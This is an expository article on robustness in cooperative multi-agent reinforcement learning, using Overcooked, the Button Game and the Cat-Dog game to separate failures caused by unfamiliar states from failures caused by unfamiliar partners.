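# Robustness to Unusual States and Robustness to Unfamiliar Partners in Deep Reinforcement Learning

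## Background: agents that learn by playing with themselves

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm changes the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network. Many agents have to act with or against others, and a common way to train them is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In games that two players win or lose together, self-play has been less successful. An agent may score very well with its own copy and then fail with an unfamiliar partner, either because the partner brings about a situation that never came up in training or because the partner's habits don't fit the agent's own. Most of the evidence on which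 of these happens, and how often, comes from a cooking game.

### The rules of Overcooked

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two chefs move around a small grid of tiles, where dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. The chefs place three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps (ticks of the game's clock) while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points for both players. At every timestep, each chef takes one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile in front of the chef. For example, a chef picks up an onion when facing an onion dispenser and puts it down when facing an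 empty counter.

The basic terms of reinforcement learning apply directly to this game. A state is a full description of the kitchen at one timestep: where the chefs stand, which way they face, what they hold, and what is in each pot and on the counters. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its action, here a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each of the six actions. The reward is the number of points earned in a timestep, which is usually zero. An episode is one full game, usually 400 timesteps in Carroll and colleagues' experiments. An agent's partner is the other chef.

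Five kitchen layouts recur throughout this literature. Cramped Room is a single tight space where the chefs easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef has a separate area, one better placed for filling the pots and the other for delivering. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop that works well if both chefs walk in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the kitchen, so one chef can only pass onions and dishes across while the other cooks and serves. Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a counter, where a chef can carry onions all the way round, but handing them over the counter to the other chef is faster.

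### The game in symbols

A two-player game with a shared reward consists of a set of states $S$, action sets $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the two players, and three functions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the players take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s, a_1, a_2)$ gives the points that both players receive. The starting-state distribution $\rho(s)$ gives the probability that an episode begins in state $s$. In the standard game, $\rho$ is nearly trivial because the chefs begin at fixed positions with empty hands, and the pots are empty.

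Two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ then have an expected return, which is their average total reward over many episodes of length $H$:

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{1,t}, a_{2,t})\right], \quad s_0 \sim \rho$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later points count slightly less. Carroll and colleagues set it to 0.99 in training, but the scores they report are undiscounted totals. $J$ takes two policies because a policy in this game can only be scored with a particular partner.

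Self-play uses the same network for the agent and its partner, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises $J(\pi, \pi)$. The network starts with random weights and plays a batch of episodes with itself. A learning algorithm, in most of this work proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the network in small steps, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. The updated network plays the next batch. A chef who moves at random delivers very little soup, so Carroll and colleagues sped up early training with small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and taking the soup out. They gradually reduced these rewards to zero during training.

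The network's partner changes whenever the network does, so the network never encounters a chef who walks the other way round the ring unless it walks that way itself.

### Conventions and cross-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of this training in a much smaller game. Two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers, and they earn 1 point if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. Two copies of an agent trained together quickly settle on an arbitrary lever and score 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs have settled on their levers independently, so they match one time in ten, for an average score of 0.1.

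The choice of lever is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if both players share it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions, such as whether to pass on the left or the right. Robots that learn to avoid collisions through self-play will swerve left in some training runs and right in others, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calculates that robots from different runs would crash half the time. Other conventions are far stranger. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, one set of agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

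Hu and colleagues gave the name zero-shot coordination to the problem of cooperating well with a new partner at the first meeting, with no further training. They imagine several firms that build agents separately and must choose a training method. The firms may agree on the method beforehand, but not on the policies it produces. The best method need not be self-play, as a small change to the lever game shows. Suppose that one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine, and scores 1 with its copy but only about 0.11 on average with a stranger trained the same way. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 both with its copy and with any stranger that reasons the same way.

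The usual measurement is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Train $n$ agents with the same method and different random seeds, let every agent play with every other, and enter the scores in a square table. As *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) sets it out, the self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, where each agent meets its own copy, and the cross-play score is the mean of everything else:

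$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J(\pi_i, \pi_i), \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$$

The cross-play gap is $\text{SP} - \text{XP}$. In the first lever game it is 0.9.

In Overcooked, the gap varies greatly between kitchen layouts. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten PPO agents in self-play for each layout. In Coordination Ring, the agents averaged 214 points with their copies and 96 with each other, a gap of 118. In Cramped Room, the gap was 2. The gap also varies between implementations of nominally the same method. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), also using ten seeds and plain PPO, reports scores of 287 and 41 in Coordination Ring, a gap of 246, and a gap of 66 in Cramped Room. The gap therefore depends on the training set-up as well as the layout, so comparisons across papers need care. The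 size of the gap also doesn't reveal its cause, because cross-play scores would be low if agents had clashing conventions or if they simply performed badly in unfamiliar states.

### Cooking with people

Cross-play is an easier substitute for testing agents with human partners, which is the case most researchers care about. Carroll and colleagues studied that case directly. They suspected that self-play would not succeed in cooperative games as it had in competitive ones, because in cooperation a partner's unexpected move hurts both players. In their example, an agent plays as if its partner will choose the best branch of a small decision tree, which is worth 8 points. The partner chooses the other branch, and both get 1 point.

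The researchers first recorded people playing with people, around 16 games per kitchen, and divided the games into two sets. From each set they trained a model of a human player by behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a classification task of predicting the person's action from the state. One clone served as a training partner. The other, called the human proxy, stood in for a person at test time. The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made a clone act at random after three timesteps in the same spot. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, clones playing with themselves did much worse than people do.

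The main comparison involved four kinds of player:

- agents trained in self-play;
- agents from population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another and a mutated copy of the best one periodically replaces the worst (the mutations alter training settings such as the learning rate);
- agents trained with PPO to play with the first clone, after a warm-up in self-play in every kitchen except Forced Coordination;
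- the first clone itself.

The warm-up mattered because agents that were paired with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the cooking. The researchers also trained a reference agent with the human proxy itself, to see how high a score was possible with such an imperfect partner.

Carroll and colleagues presented their results as bar charts. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers for these baselines, and the table below shows them for four of the five kitchens. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for the two starting positions.

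| Kitchen | Self-play, with its copy | Population-based, with its own kind | Clone, with the proxy | Clone-trained agent, with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 198.8 | 216.9 | 103.5 / 110.0 | 156.4 / 163.9 |
| Coordination Ring | 190.8 | 173.8 | 59.0 / 70.0 | 126.4 / 129.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 151.9 | 169.5 | 20.5 / 31.0 | 58.9 / 76.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 122.3 | 140.1 | 38.0 / 44.0 | 69.5 / 57.6 |

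At 20 points a soup, two copies of the self-play agent deliver nearly ten soups per game in Cramped Room. Carroll and colleagues found that when paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population-based agents struggled to match even the clone. If Coordination Ring follows that pattern, an agent that scores about 190 points with its copy scores something like 60 or 70 with the proxy. Some of that loss comes from the proxy's own poor cooking, which no partner could make up for. But the clone-trained agent scored almost 130 there, and the reference agent scored even higher, so much of the loss came from how the self-play agent played.

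In the fifth kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, the clone-trained agent scored 178.8 from one starting position but only 72.6 from the other, where the plain clone scored about 137. Carroll and colleagues think training went badly in one of the two positions and left the agent relying on its partner for most of the work.

They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). The effect was weaker than in simulation, and the comparison with self-play is somewhat fragile because the researchers left out games in which the person made no attempt to cooperate, and including them raises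 the p-value to .06. One of the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, also points out that in one results figure of the submitted version, the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replicated the basic result in a larger study, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They rebuilt the game, used a different learning algorithm, gave the agents a different view of the kitchen, and had 114 people play with them. Agents trained with a clone again scored significantly higher than self-play agents (p < .001).

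Carroll and colleagues also watched the games and saw that in Asymmetric Advantages the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for someone to collect soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring the agents usually moved in only one direction for a given part of the task, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. People learned to work around such habits during a game, which the proxy could not do. This is probably one reason self-play looked less bad with people than with the proxy.

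### A rival explanation

The natural reading of these results is that agents need to learn about people, but Carroll and colleagues raise another in their discussion. A clone behaves more randomly than a well-trained agent, so an agent that practises with one encounters a wider variety of states. Perhaps this variety explains the results, and whether the clone resembled a human made no difference.

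They thought this unlikely for two reasons. The first is that agents from population-based training failed in the same way, even though that method is supposed to make agents more robust than self-play does. This is weak evidence because the population had only three members. Strouse and colleagues suspect that such a small population lost its diversity, in which case it would have added few new states.

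The other reason matters more. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner, a program that computes a near-optimal joint plan for both chefs, takes its own first action, observes what the partner did and plans again. A planner has no training states to stray from and can work out a sensible move from any state. Its score still dropped sharply with the human proxy, apparently largely because it expected a partner who moved without wasting a step. A wrong expectation about the partner can therefore lower the score even without unfamiliar states. However, the planner was practical in only two of the five kitchens, and its drop in score does not show how much of a neural network's loss has the same cause.

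Carroll and colleagues wrote that deep reinforcement learning on a sufficiently wide set of states "could recoup most of the lost performance". Each agent in their study had trained in only one kitchen. They wanted next to train one agent to work in arbitrary kitchens, where the variety of states might lead agents trained through self-play to learn the more general ways of coordinating that people use.

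## Two ways to fail: unusual states and unfamiliar partners

One of Carroll and colleagues' two explanations is that self-play training lacks practice in enough different states, and the other is that it lacks practice with the right kind of partner. To compare them, let $J(\pi, \mu; \nu)$ be the expected return when the agent follows policy $\pi$, its partner follows policy $\mu$, and the first state of each episode comes from the starting-state distribution $\nu$. Self-play maximises $J(\pi, \pi; \rho_0)$, where $\rho_0$ is the game's standard starting-state distribution. A policy can reach that maximum and still do badly for any other partner policy $\mu$ or starting-state distribution $\nu$.

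State robustness is the ability to act well when $\nu$ changes and the partner stays the same. For example, an Overcooked game might begin with dishes scattered over the counters while the same network controls both chefs. Partner robustness is the ability to act well when $\mu$ changes and $\nu$ stays the same. In that case, the kitchen looks normal at the start, but the other chef walks round the ring in the opposite direction.

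A test of state robustness is cleaner when the partner can cope with the unusual states. A copy of the agent runs the same network, so an unusual start throws both chefs off at once. Choosing $\nu$ is also difficult, because nobody knows which states an agent will meet once people use it. Rohin Shah, a co-author of Carroll and colleagues' paper, says in a podcast interview, TalkRL's *Rohin Shah* (2022), that a designer who knew the distribution of those states would train on it.

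### The best achievable score

A drop in $J$ is not always the agent's fault. Suppose that in Forced Coordination, where one chef has to pass ingredients to the other, the partner never moves. The pair delivers nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent scores zero without having made a mistake. A fair measure compares the agent with the best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner from those starting states:

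$$L(\pi, \mu; \nu) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \mu; \nu) - J(\pi, \mu; \nu)$$

The loss $L$ is zero if no policy could have done better, as with the motionless partner, and positive otherwise. Scores from unusual states need the same correction, because an unusual state can make points easier or harder to earn. If an episode begins with a finished soup in every pot, an agent might beat its usual average and still miss several deliveries it could have made.

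In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent scores roughly 125 points less with the human proxy than with a copy of itself. The clone-trained agent's score with the same proxy shows that at least about 65 of those points were achievable, so the proxy's poor cooking explains at most about 60.

*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for evaluating zero-shot coordination, uses a metric called Best Response Proximity to correct for differences in partners' ability, which a plain average of returns does not account for. For each test partner, the metric compares the agent's return with that of an approximate best response to the same partner.

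The true maximum is rarely known, so researchers usually have to estimate it by training a separate agent with each partner. If that training goes badly, the estimate will be too low and $L$ will look smaller than it is. In Asymmetric Advantages, the clone-trained agent did far worse than the plain clone from one starting position. Treating the trained agent as a best response there would have underestimated every other agent's loss by more than 60 points.

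### A criterion based on the partner

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, give a practical way to sort test situations. They wrote a suite of short tests for Overcooked agents, each with a situation and a condition for success. A test measures robustness to unusual states if its success condition would stay about the same with a different partner, and robustness to unfamiliar partners if the condition depends on the type of partner.

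In one example from Knott and colleagues, a pot needs an onion, the partner is already holding a dish, and the agent is in the best position to fetch the onion. Fetching it is right however the partner plays, so this tests state robustness. In another, the agent is in the way of a partner who is carrying a soup and insists on delivering it. The agent should step aside, but only because this partner will not. In a third, the partner has left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the whole job. The agent cannot tell from a single snapshot of the kitchen that the partner has left, so it needs a memory of the last few timesteps. Knott and colleagues put tests that require memory in a separate category.

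The word "approximately" is necessary because, for almost any state, one can invent a partner who would change the right action, such as a chef who always drops the dish and runs for the onion. The criterion works if the right action is the same for every partner the agent is at all likely to meet.

It also classifies situations rather than causes of failure. An agent may block a partner carrying soup because it expects the partner to give way, as its copy would. But two copies that always circulate in the same direction never meet head-on, so the agent may also be in a state for which it learned no sensible behaviour in training. It would then fail a partner test because of the unusual state. Two guessing games, each small enough to solve by hand, isolate the two causes.

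### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game so that a newcomer can fail only because of unseen states. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Bob sees which of $2N$ light bulbs comes on and guesses which pet Alice saw. Both players get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

The wiring makes the game easy. The buttons are numbered from 0, and $p$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Pressing button $a$ lights bulb $2a + p$, so button 3 lights bulb 6 if the pet is a cat and bulb 7 if it is a dog. The bulb's number is even for a cat and odd for a dog whichever button Alice presses, so Bob can always identify the pet.

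Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents in self-play. The agents did well with their own partners but badly with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned only about the few bulbs his own Alice lit. As a rough calculation, suppose there are ten buttons, each Alice settles on one button per pet at random, and Bob's guess for an unfamiliar bulb is no better than a coin toss. With an unfamiliar Alice, Bob sees a bulb he knows one time in ten and earns 10 points, while his other guesses average zero. The expected cross-play score is therefore 1, compared with 10 in self-play.

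The researchers also trained a Bob as a best response to an Alice who presses buttons at random. This Bob sees every bulb, learns the rule about even and odd numbers, and scores perfectly with all ten Alices. None of them presses buttons at random, so his training taught him nothing about their habits and helped only by showing him more states. A single policy for Bob achieves $L = 0$ with every possible Alice, so partner robustness follows from state robustness.

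### The Cat-Dog game

The Button Game adapts a game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). Alice again sees a cat or a dog, but a barrier hides the pet from Bob and there is only one light bulb. Alice can leave the bulb off or turn it on without losing points. She can also remove the barrier, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the pet, or bail out, which ends the game with 1 point. Bob can then guess the pet, for 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong, or bail out for 0.5.

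The light is informative only if both players use the same code, and two codes work equally well. The table gives the joint score for each combination, assuming that every Bob names the pet correctly if he sees it.

| Alice's policy | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog | Bob bails out unless he sees the pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the light on for a cat | +10 | −10 | +0.5 |
| Turns the light on for a dog | −10 | +10 | +0.5 |
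| Removes the barrier | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Bails out | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, and every pair learned to use the free light. When the researchers paired each Alice with each Bob, about half the pairings scored +10 and the rest scored −10. Every Bob had seen the light both on and off many times, so a mismatched Bob is in a familiar state when he confidently gives the wrong answer.

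Removing the barrier is a grounded signal, meaning it conveys the information without any agreement between the players. It is worth 5 points with any partner who names what he sees. If Alice thinks Bob shares her code with probability $q$, signalling with the light is worth $10q - 10(1 - q) = 20q - 10$ points on average. This exceeds 5 only if $q$ is above 0.75. With a stranger, $q$ is 0.5 and the light is worth 0 points on average, so she should remove the barrier. She never has a reason to do this in self-play, because her partner is a copy of herself and $q$ is 1.

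Training with a random partner, which solved the Button Game, does not help here. If Alice acts at random, the light carries no information, so Bob learns to bail out when he sees it. If Bob acts at random, Alice learns to bail out immediately, because he averages about 0.17 points after a signal and giving up 5 points to show him the pet gains nothing. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained this way do bail out.

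The paper's own method, off-belief learning, changes one assumption. Each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they were random, but expects the partner to act sensibly from now on. Bob still learns nothing from the light, but Alice can count on him to name a pet he can see. For her, the light is now worth 0.5, bailing out 1 and removing the barrier 5. Every training run therefore learns to remove the barrier, and agents score 5 with both their copies and agents from other runs. In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, agents trained by one round of this method average 20.92 with their copies and 20.85 with agents from other runs.

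No single policy achieves $L = 0$ with both kinds of Bob. An Alice who uses one code loses nothing with half of the Bobs and 20 points with the rest. An Alice who removes the barrier loses 5 points with every Bob. This trade-off makes partner robustness a separate problem. In a longer game, an agent can partly escape the trade-off by watching its partner and adapting, but Cat-Dog ends after one signal.

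Large language models have made the same mistake without any self-play. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) described the Cat-Dog game to several models and told them to aim for high scores with unfamiliar partners. Pairs of different models averaged well below the safe 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither code was better but still chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" most naturally meant dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the barrier. When the researchers added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently removed the barrier too.

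Newer models do much better in a harder version of the problem. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write programs that play OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' extension of Overcooked. In two of its kitchens, only one chef can see which recipe to cook. That chef can either signal with an arbitrary code, such as an ingredient left on a counter, or press a button that reveals the recipe but lowers the score. In the simpler kitchen, ordinary self-play agents average 154 with their copies and −55 with each other, since wrong deliveries lose points. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 138 with their copies and 137 with each other. The model could test its programs only with their own copies, but it was told to write a policy that would work with strangers. Practising with a copy therefore doesn't rule out playing well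 with strangers, and self-play has trouble because it also makes the score with the copy its goal.

### Why the two failures are entangled

In most games the two failures occur together, because the partner's actions help determine which states come up. For policies that depend only on the current state, the return can be split by state:

$$J(\pi, \mu; \nu) = \sum_{s} d_{\pi,\mu,\nu}(s)\; r_{\pi,\mu}(s)$$

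Here $d_{\pi,\mu,\nu}(s)$ is the visitation distribution, or how often state $s$ occurs (with later visits discounted), and $r_{\pi,\mu}(s)$ is the average reward the two policies earn in that state. Changing $\nu$ affects only $d$, while changing $\mu$ affects both $d$ and $r$, because the new partner leads the agent into different states and behaves differently in them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the same shift, in which policies that have adapted to each other generate the training episodes, so replacing one changes the distribution of episodes.

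There is a sense in which a partner simply is part of the environment. Knott and colleagues point out that if the partner's policy is fixed, one can fold it into the transition function. For a partner that reacts only to the current state, with $a$ as the agent's action and $b$ as the partner's, this gives

$$T_\mu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \mu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

To the agent, an unfamiliar partner then makes objects in the kitchen move according to unfamiliar rules. The partner's policy is a hidden variable that the agent can only infer from what happens.

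This is why a low cross-play score doesn't show what caused it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* makes a similar point, that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed but not what it was or where in the game it operated. The Button Game suggests that such a drop doesn't even show that a convention existed. Scores there collapse when the partners change, although Alice's favourite button is not a convention in the relevant sense, since it works with any Bob who has learned to read the bulbs.

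The unfamiliar partner is also outside its own training states. If two agents from different training runs meet in a corridor and both freeze, the low score reflects two failures. Gessler and colleagues add a third possible cause of low scores, unrelated to coordination. Some training runs are unstable or get stuck on a mediocre policy, and the resulting agents play badly with anyone. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* guards against this by keeping only implementations that reach a sufficient self-play score.

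One might hope to divide the loss by changing the states and the partner one at a time. The result depends on the order, as the ten-button version of the Button Game shows. Take a Bob trained in self-play, and let an unusual start be an episode that begins with a random bulb already lit to match the pet. His expected scores are:

| | His own Alice | An unfamiliar Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses a button as usual | 10 | 1 |
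| A random bulb is already lit | 1 | 1 |

Bob loses 9 points between the top left cell and the bottom right. Change the states first, and his score falls from 10 to 1 before the unfamiliar Alice arrives, so the states appear to cause the whole loss. Change the partner first, and the partner appears to cause all of it. Averaging the two routes would assign 4.5 points to each, which is no more informative. In general, the two routes agree only if

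$$J(\pi, \pi; \rho_0) - J(\pi, \pi; \nu) = J(\pi, \mu; \rho_0) - J(\pi, \mu; \nu)$$

That is, the unusual states must lower the score by the same amount with either partner. In the table, they lower it by 9 points with Bob's own Alice and not at all with the other.

By Knott and colleagues' criterion, Bob's failure is clearly a failure to handle an unusual state, because the right guess for bulb 7 is "dog" whoever pressed the button. The arithmetic doesn't settle this. Another approach is to fix one failure in training and measure how much of the cross-play gap disappears, as Gessler and colleagues did for the original Overcooked kitchens.

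Entanglement also occurs in the Cat-Dog game. Suppose a cautious Alice removes the barrier for a Bob who has practised only with the light and so may never have seen the pet directly. If he guesses at random, the pair averages −5 instead of +5. Alice has done what a newcomer should, but the pair fails because Bob lacks state robustness.

### Difficult environments and difficult partners

In the TalkRL interview, the host asked Shah whether cooperative training could have some of the pressure that competition provides. Shah said it could, and described methods that treat the environment as the competitor and search for situations in which the agent's current policy fails. In his view, training on these difficult cases makes an agent robust to environments but not necessarily to partners.

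The "not necessarily" is accurate. In the Button Game, an adversary that chose which bulb to light would soon force Bob to learn the even-odd rule, and he would then play perfectly with every Alice. But in the Cat-Dog game, an adversary that chose the pet, or set the light before Bob's turn, could never teach him which code an unfamiliar partner uses.

Shah explained why making the partner the adversary, the obvious next step, fails in Overcooked. A hostile chef can stand in front of the serving area for the whole game, so the agent scores zero whatever it does. The best response also scores zero, so $L$ is zero and there is nothing to learn. Shah suggested instead a partner that becomes harder to work with as the agent improves, which keeps the agent at the edge of its abilities.

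*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) combines both ideas by training the agent on difficult pairings of kitchen and partner. It judges difficulty by the agent's return. A low return alone doesn't show whether a partner is difficult or impossible to work with, so a method of this kind needs a pool of partners that at least attempt the task of making soup.

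## Why self-play agents act incoherently in states they never trained on

Carroll and colleagues put their trained agents online for anyone to cook with. Gessler and colleagues tried them in Cramped Room, the simplest of the five kitchens, and left plates on several counters. Every step of the recipe was still possible, but the agents stopped making progress. They stood still in corners, or put an onion on a counter, picked it up and put it down again. The agents trained with a human clone had the same trouble as those trained by self-play.

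Cross-play can easily miss this failure. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents had almost no cross-play gap in Cramped Room, presumably because agents from other training runs don't leave plates lying around either.

Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) give a second example in *PopGen*. They trained agents with a group of self-play partners that spent most of their time bringing onions to the pot. When the researchers then paired the agents with scripted chefs that only fetch dishes and serve, the agents brought almost no onions and the team scored zero. The same agents averaged 242 points with a chef that filled the pot and started it. The training partners were weak players, since hardly any of them ever served a soup when paired with their own copies, so better training might have avoided some of this. Still, fetching an onion for an empty pot while the partner holds a dish is close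 to Knott and colleagues' example of a situation where the right action doesn't depend on the partner.

### The gradient counts only visited states

PPO is a policy gradient method, which means that it changes the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. For one chef, with the partner's policy held fixed, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a)$$

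Here $d(s)$ is the visitation distribution, and $Q(s, a)$ is the chef's expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its policy. The inner sum makes the better actions in state $s$ more likely, and the outer sum weights that effect by how often $s$ occurs. In self-play, the other chef runs the same network and adds a second sum of the same form, also weighted by $d(s)$.

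Suppose that in some state, fetching an onion is worth 100 points more than standing still. If the state comes up once in every thousand timesteps, that difference noticeably affects the weights. If the state never comes up, $d(s)$ is zero, so the whole term is zero and the difference has no effect. In practice, the algorithm estimates the sum from a batch of recent episodes, so a state missing from the batch contributes nothing to the update.

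Training still changes what the agent does in unvisited states, because the same weights determine its behaviour in every state. But those changes are side effects of adjustments that raised the score in the states it did visit.

### Coverage shrinks as the agents improve

An untrained network chooses actions almost at random and wanders through a wide range of states. As training makes the policy more deterministic, that range narrows. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) measures how quickly it narrows in Key2Door, a small single-player task. The agent starts near the left end of a corridor and has to fetch a key from that end and carry it to a door at the right end. It reaches the door without the key only if it wanders there before fetching the key. The table shows how often the agent is at the door without the key as the policy becomes more deterministic.

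| Probability of choosing the best action | Share of visits to the last cell without the key |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.9% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | below 0.1% |

A policy that chooses the best action nine times in ten is still fairly random, but it now almost never encounters the keyless state.

In self-play, both players become more predictable together. If each chef departs from their shared routine in 1% of timesteps, a 400-step episode contains about eight departures. At 0.01%, ten episodes contain fewer than one departure on average. Many odd arrangements of objects require several departures. Three particular departures in a row happen once in a million opportunities if each has a 1 in 100 chance, and once in a billion if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

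Teiletche and colleagues observed this commitment to one routine in a game where two players score by meeting at any of four equally good landmarks. They had each of 20 self-play policies play 20 episodes with a copy of itself. Thirteen policies used a single landmark in all 20 episodes, and none used more than two.

### A state that occurs once in a million episodes

Suppose an agent trains for 100 million timesteps. At 400 timesteps per episode, that is 250,000 episodes. If two copies of the agent produce a certain arrangement of objects once in a million episodes, the expected number of times it occurs during training is

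$$250{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.25$$

A training run has a $1 - e^{-0.25}$, or about 22%, chance of ever including this arrangement. A person who leaves plates wherever is convenient might produce it in one game out of ten, which is 100,000 times as often as in self-play.

These numbers are in a realistic range. Most of the methods compared in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* trained for 30 million timesteps, one for 100 million and one for 3 billion. With 30 million, the expected count in the example falls to 0.075. With 3 billion, it rises to 7.5, but those episodes would be scattered among 7.5 million.

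Longer training can't cover every state. In a kitchen with ten free counters, each of which can be empty or hold an onion, a dish or a soup, there are $4^{10}$ arrangements of objects, or about a million. Each arrangement can occur with the chefs in many positions and the pots at different stages of cooking. In states it never trained on, an agent therefore has to rely on what it learned in others.

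### What the network does in an unfamiliar state

The network assigns a probability to each of the six actions, however much the input differs from the training states. It has no output reserved for unfamiliar states. In such a state, the most likely action depends on how weights fitted to other states happen to transform the input.

An agent can still act sensibly in a state it never trained on. If the network's output depends on what is in the pot but not on a plate in a far corner, the agent will cook as usual when the plate is there. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off behind this with a mathematical model in which the agent groups states, learns about some of the groups and makes arbitrary predictions in the rest. With fewer groups, a new state is more likely to belong to one the agent has learned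 about, but groups that are too coarse combine states that need different actions.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) gave an early demonstration of bad extrapolation. It used Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man in which the player scores by travelling along the line segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates $Q(s, a)$ for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. In training, it had always started from the same position. In one example, the researchers filled in one segment before the game began, which left the player slightly closer to finishing the level. The agent's score fell about tenfold.

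The researchers then ran larger tests in which they filled in one to four segments or moved the player's starting point. The agent mostly stood still, and an enemy often caught it before it had completed a single segment. Agents that trained with these changes reached 77% and 90% of the ordinary score, so the changes didn't make the game much harder. The original agent also overestimated how many points it would earn from the altered states, although its estimates in ordinary play were roughly right.

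Witty and colleagues found that agents generalised worse if they trained until their scores stopped improving than if they stopped earlier. One would expect this if training narrows the range of states agents encounter, but the effect was small.

### How one bad action leads to others

A poor action in an unfamiliar state usually leads to another unfamiliar state, where the next action is no more reliable. Suppose that something knocks the agent off its routine with probability 0.001 per timestep. If each disturbance costs one timestep, a 400-step episode loses 0.4 timesteps on average. If the agent never gets back to its routine after the first disturbance, the expected number of timesteps it spends on the routine is

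$$\sum_{t=0}^{399} 0.999^t = \frac{1 - 0.999^{400}}{0.001} \approx 330$$

The episode then loses about 70 timesteps, over 150 times as many. An unfamiliar partner will cause disturbances more often. At one disturbance per 100 timesteps, an agent that never recovers spends about 98 of the 400 timesteps on its routine.

Overcooked agents can get stuck even though almost any mistake in the game is easy to undo. In the onion loop, for example, a chef repeatedly picks up an onion from a counter and puts it back. This could happen if the network's most likely action is to pick up the onion when the chef's hands are empty, and to put it down when the chef is holding it in front of an empty counter. Putting it down returns the kitchen to its earlier state, so the network produces the same output as before. Both actions may have been useful in training, when one chef was passing onions to the other.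 A chef who keeps walking into a wall is in an even shorter loop, because the state doesn't change.

A stuck agent that samples from its action probabilities will eventually get unstuck. But if the repeated action has a probability of 0.999, this takes 1,000 timesteps on average, and the game lasts only 400. Carroll and colleagues had their human clones take random actions when stuck. This would free a chef who keeps walking into a wall, but not one who keeps moving the same onion.

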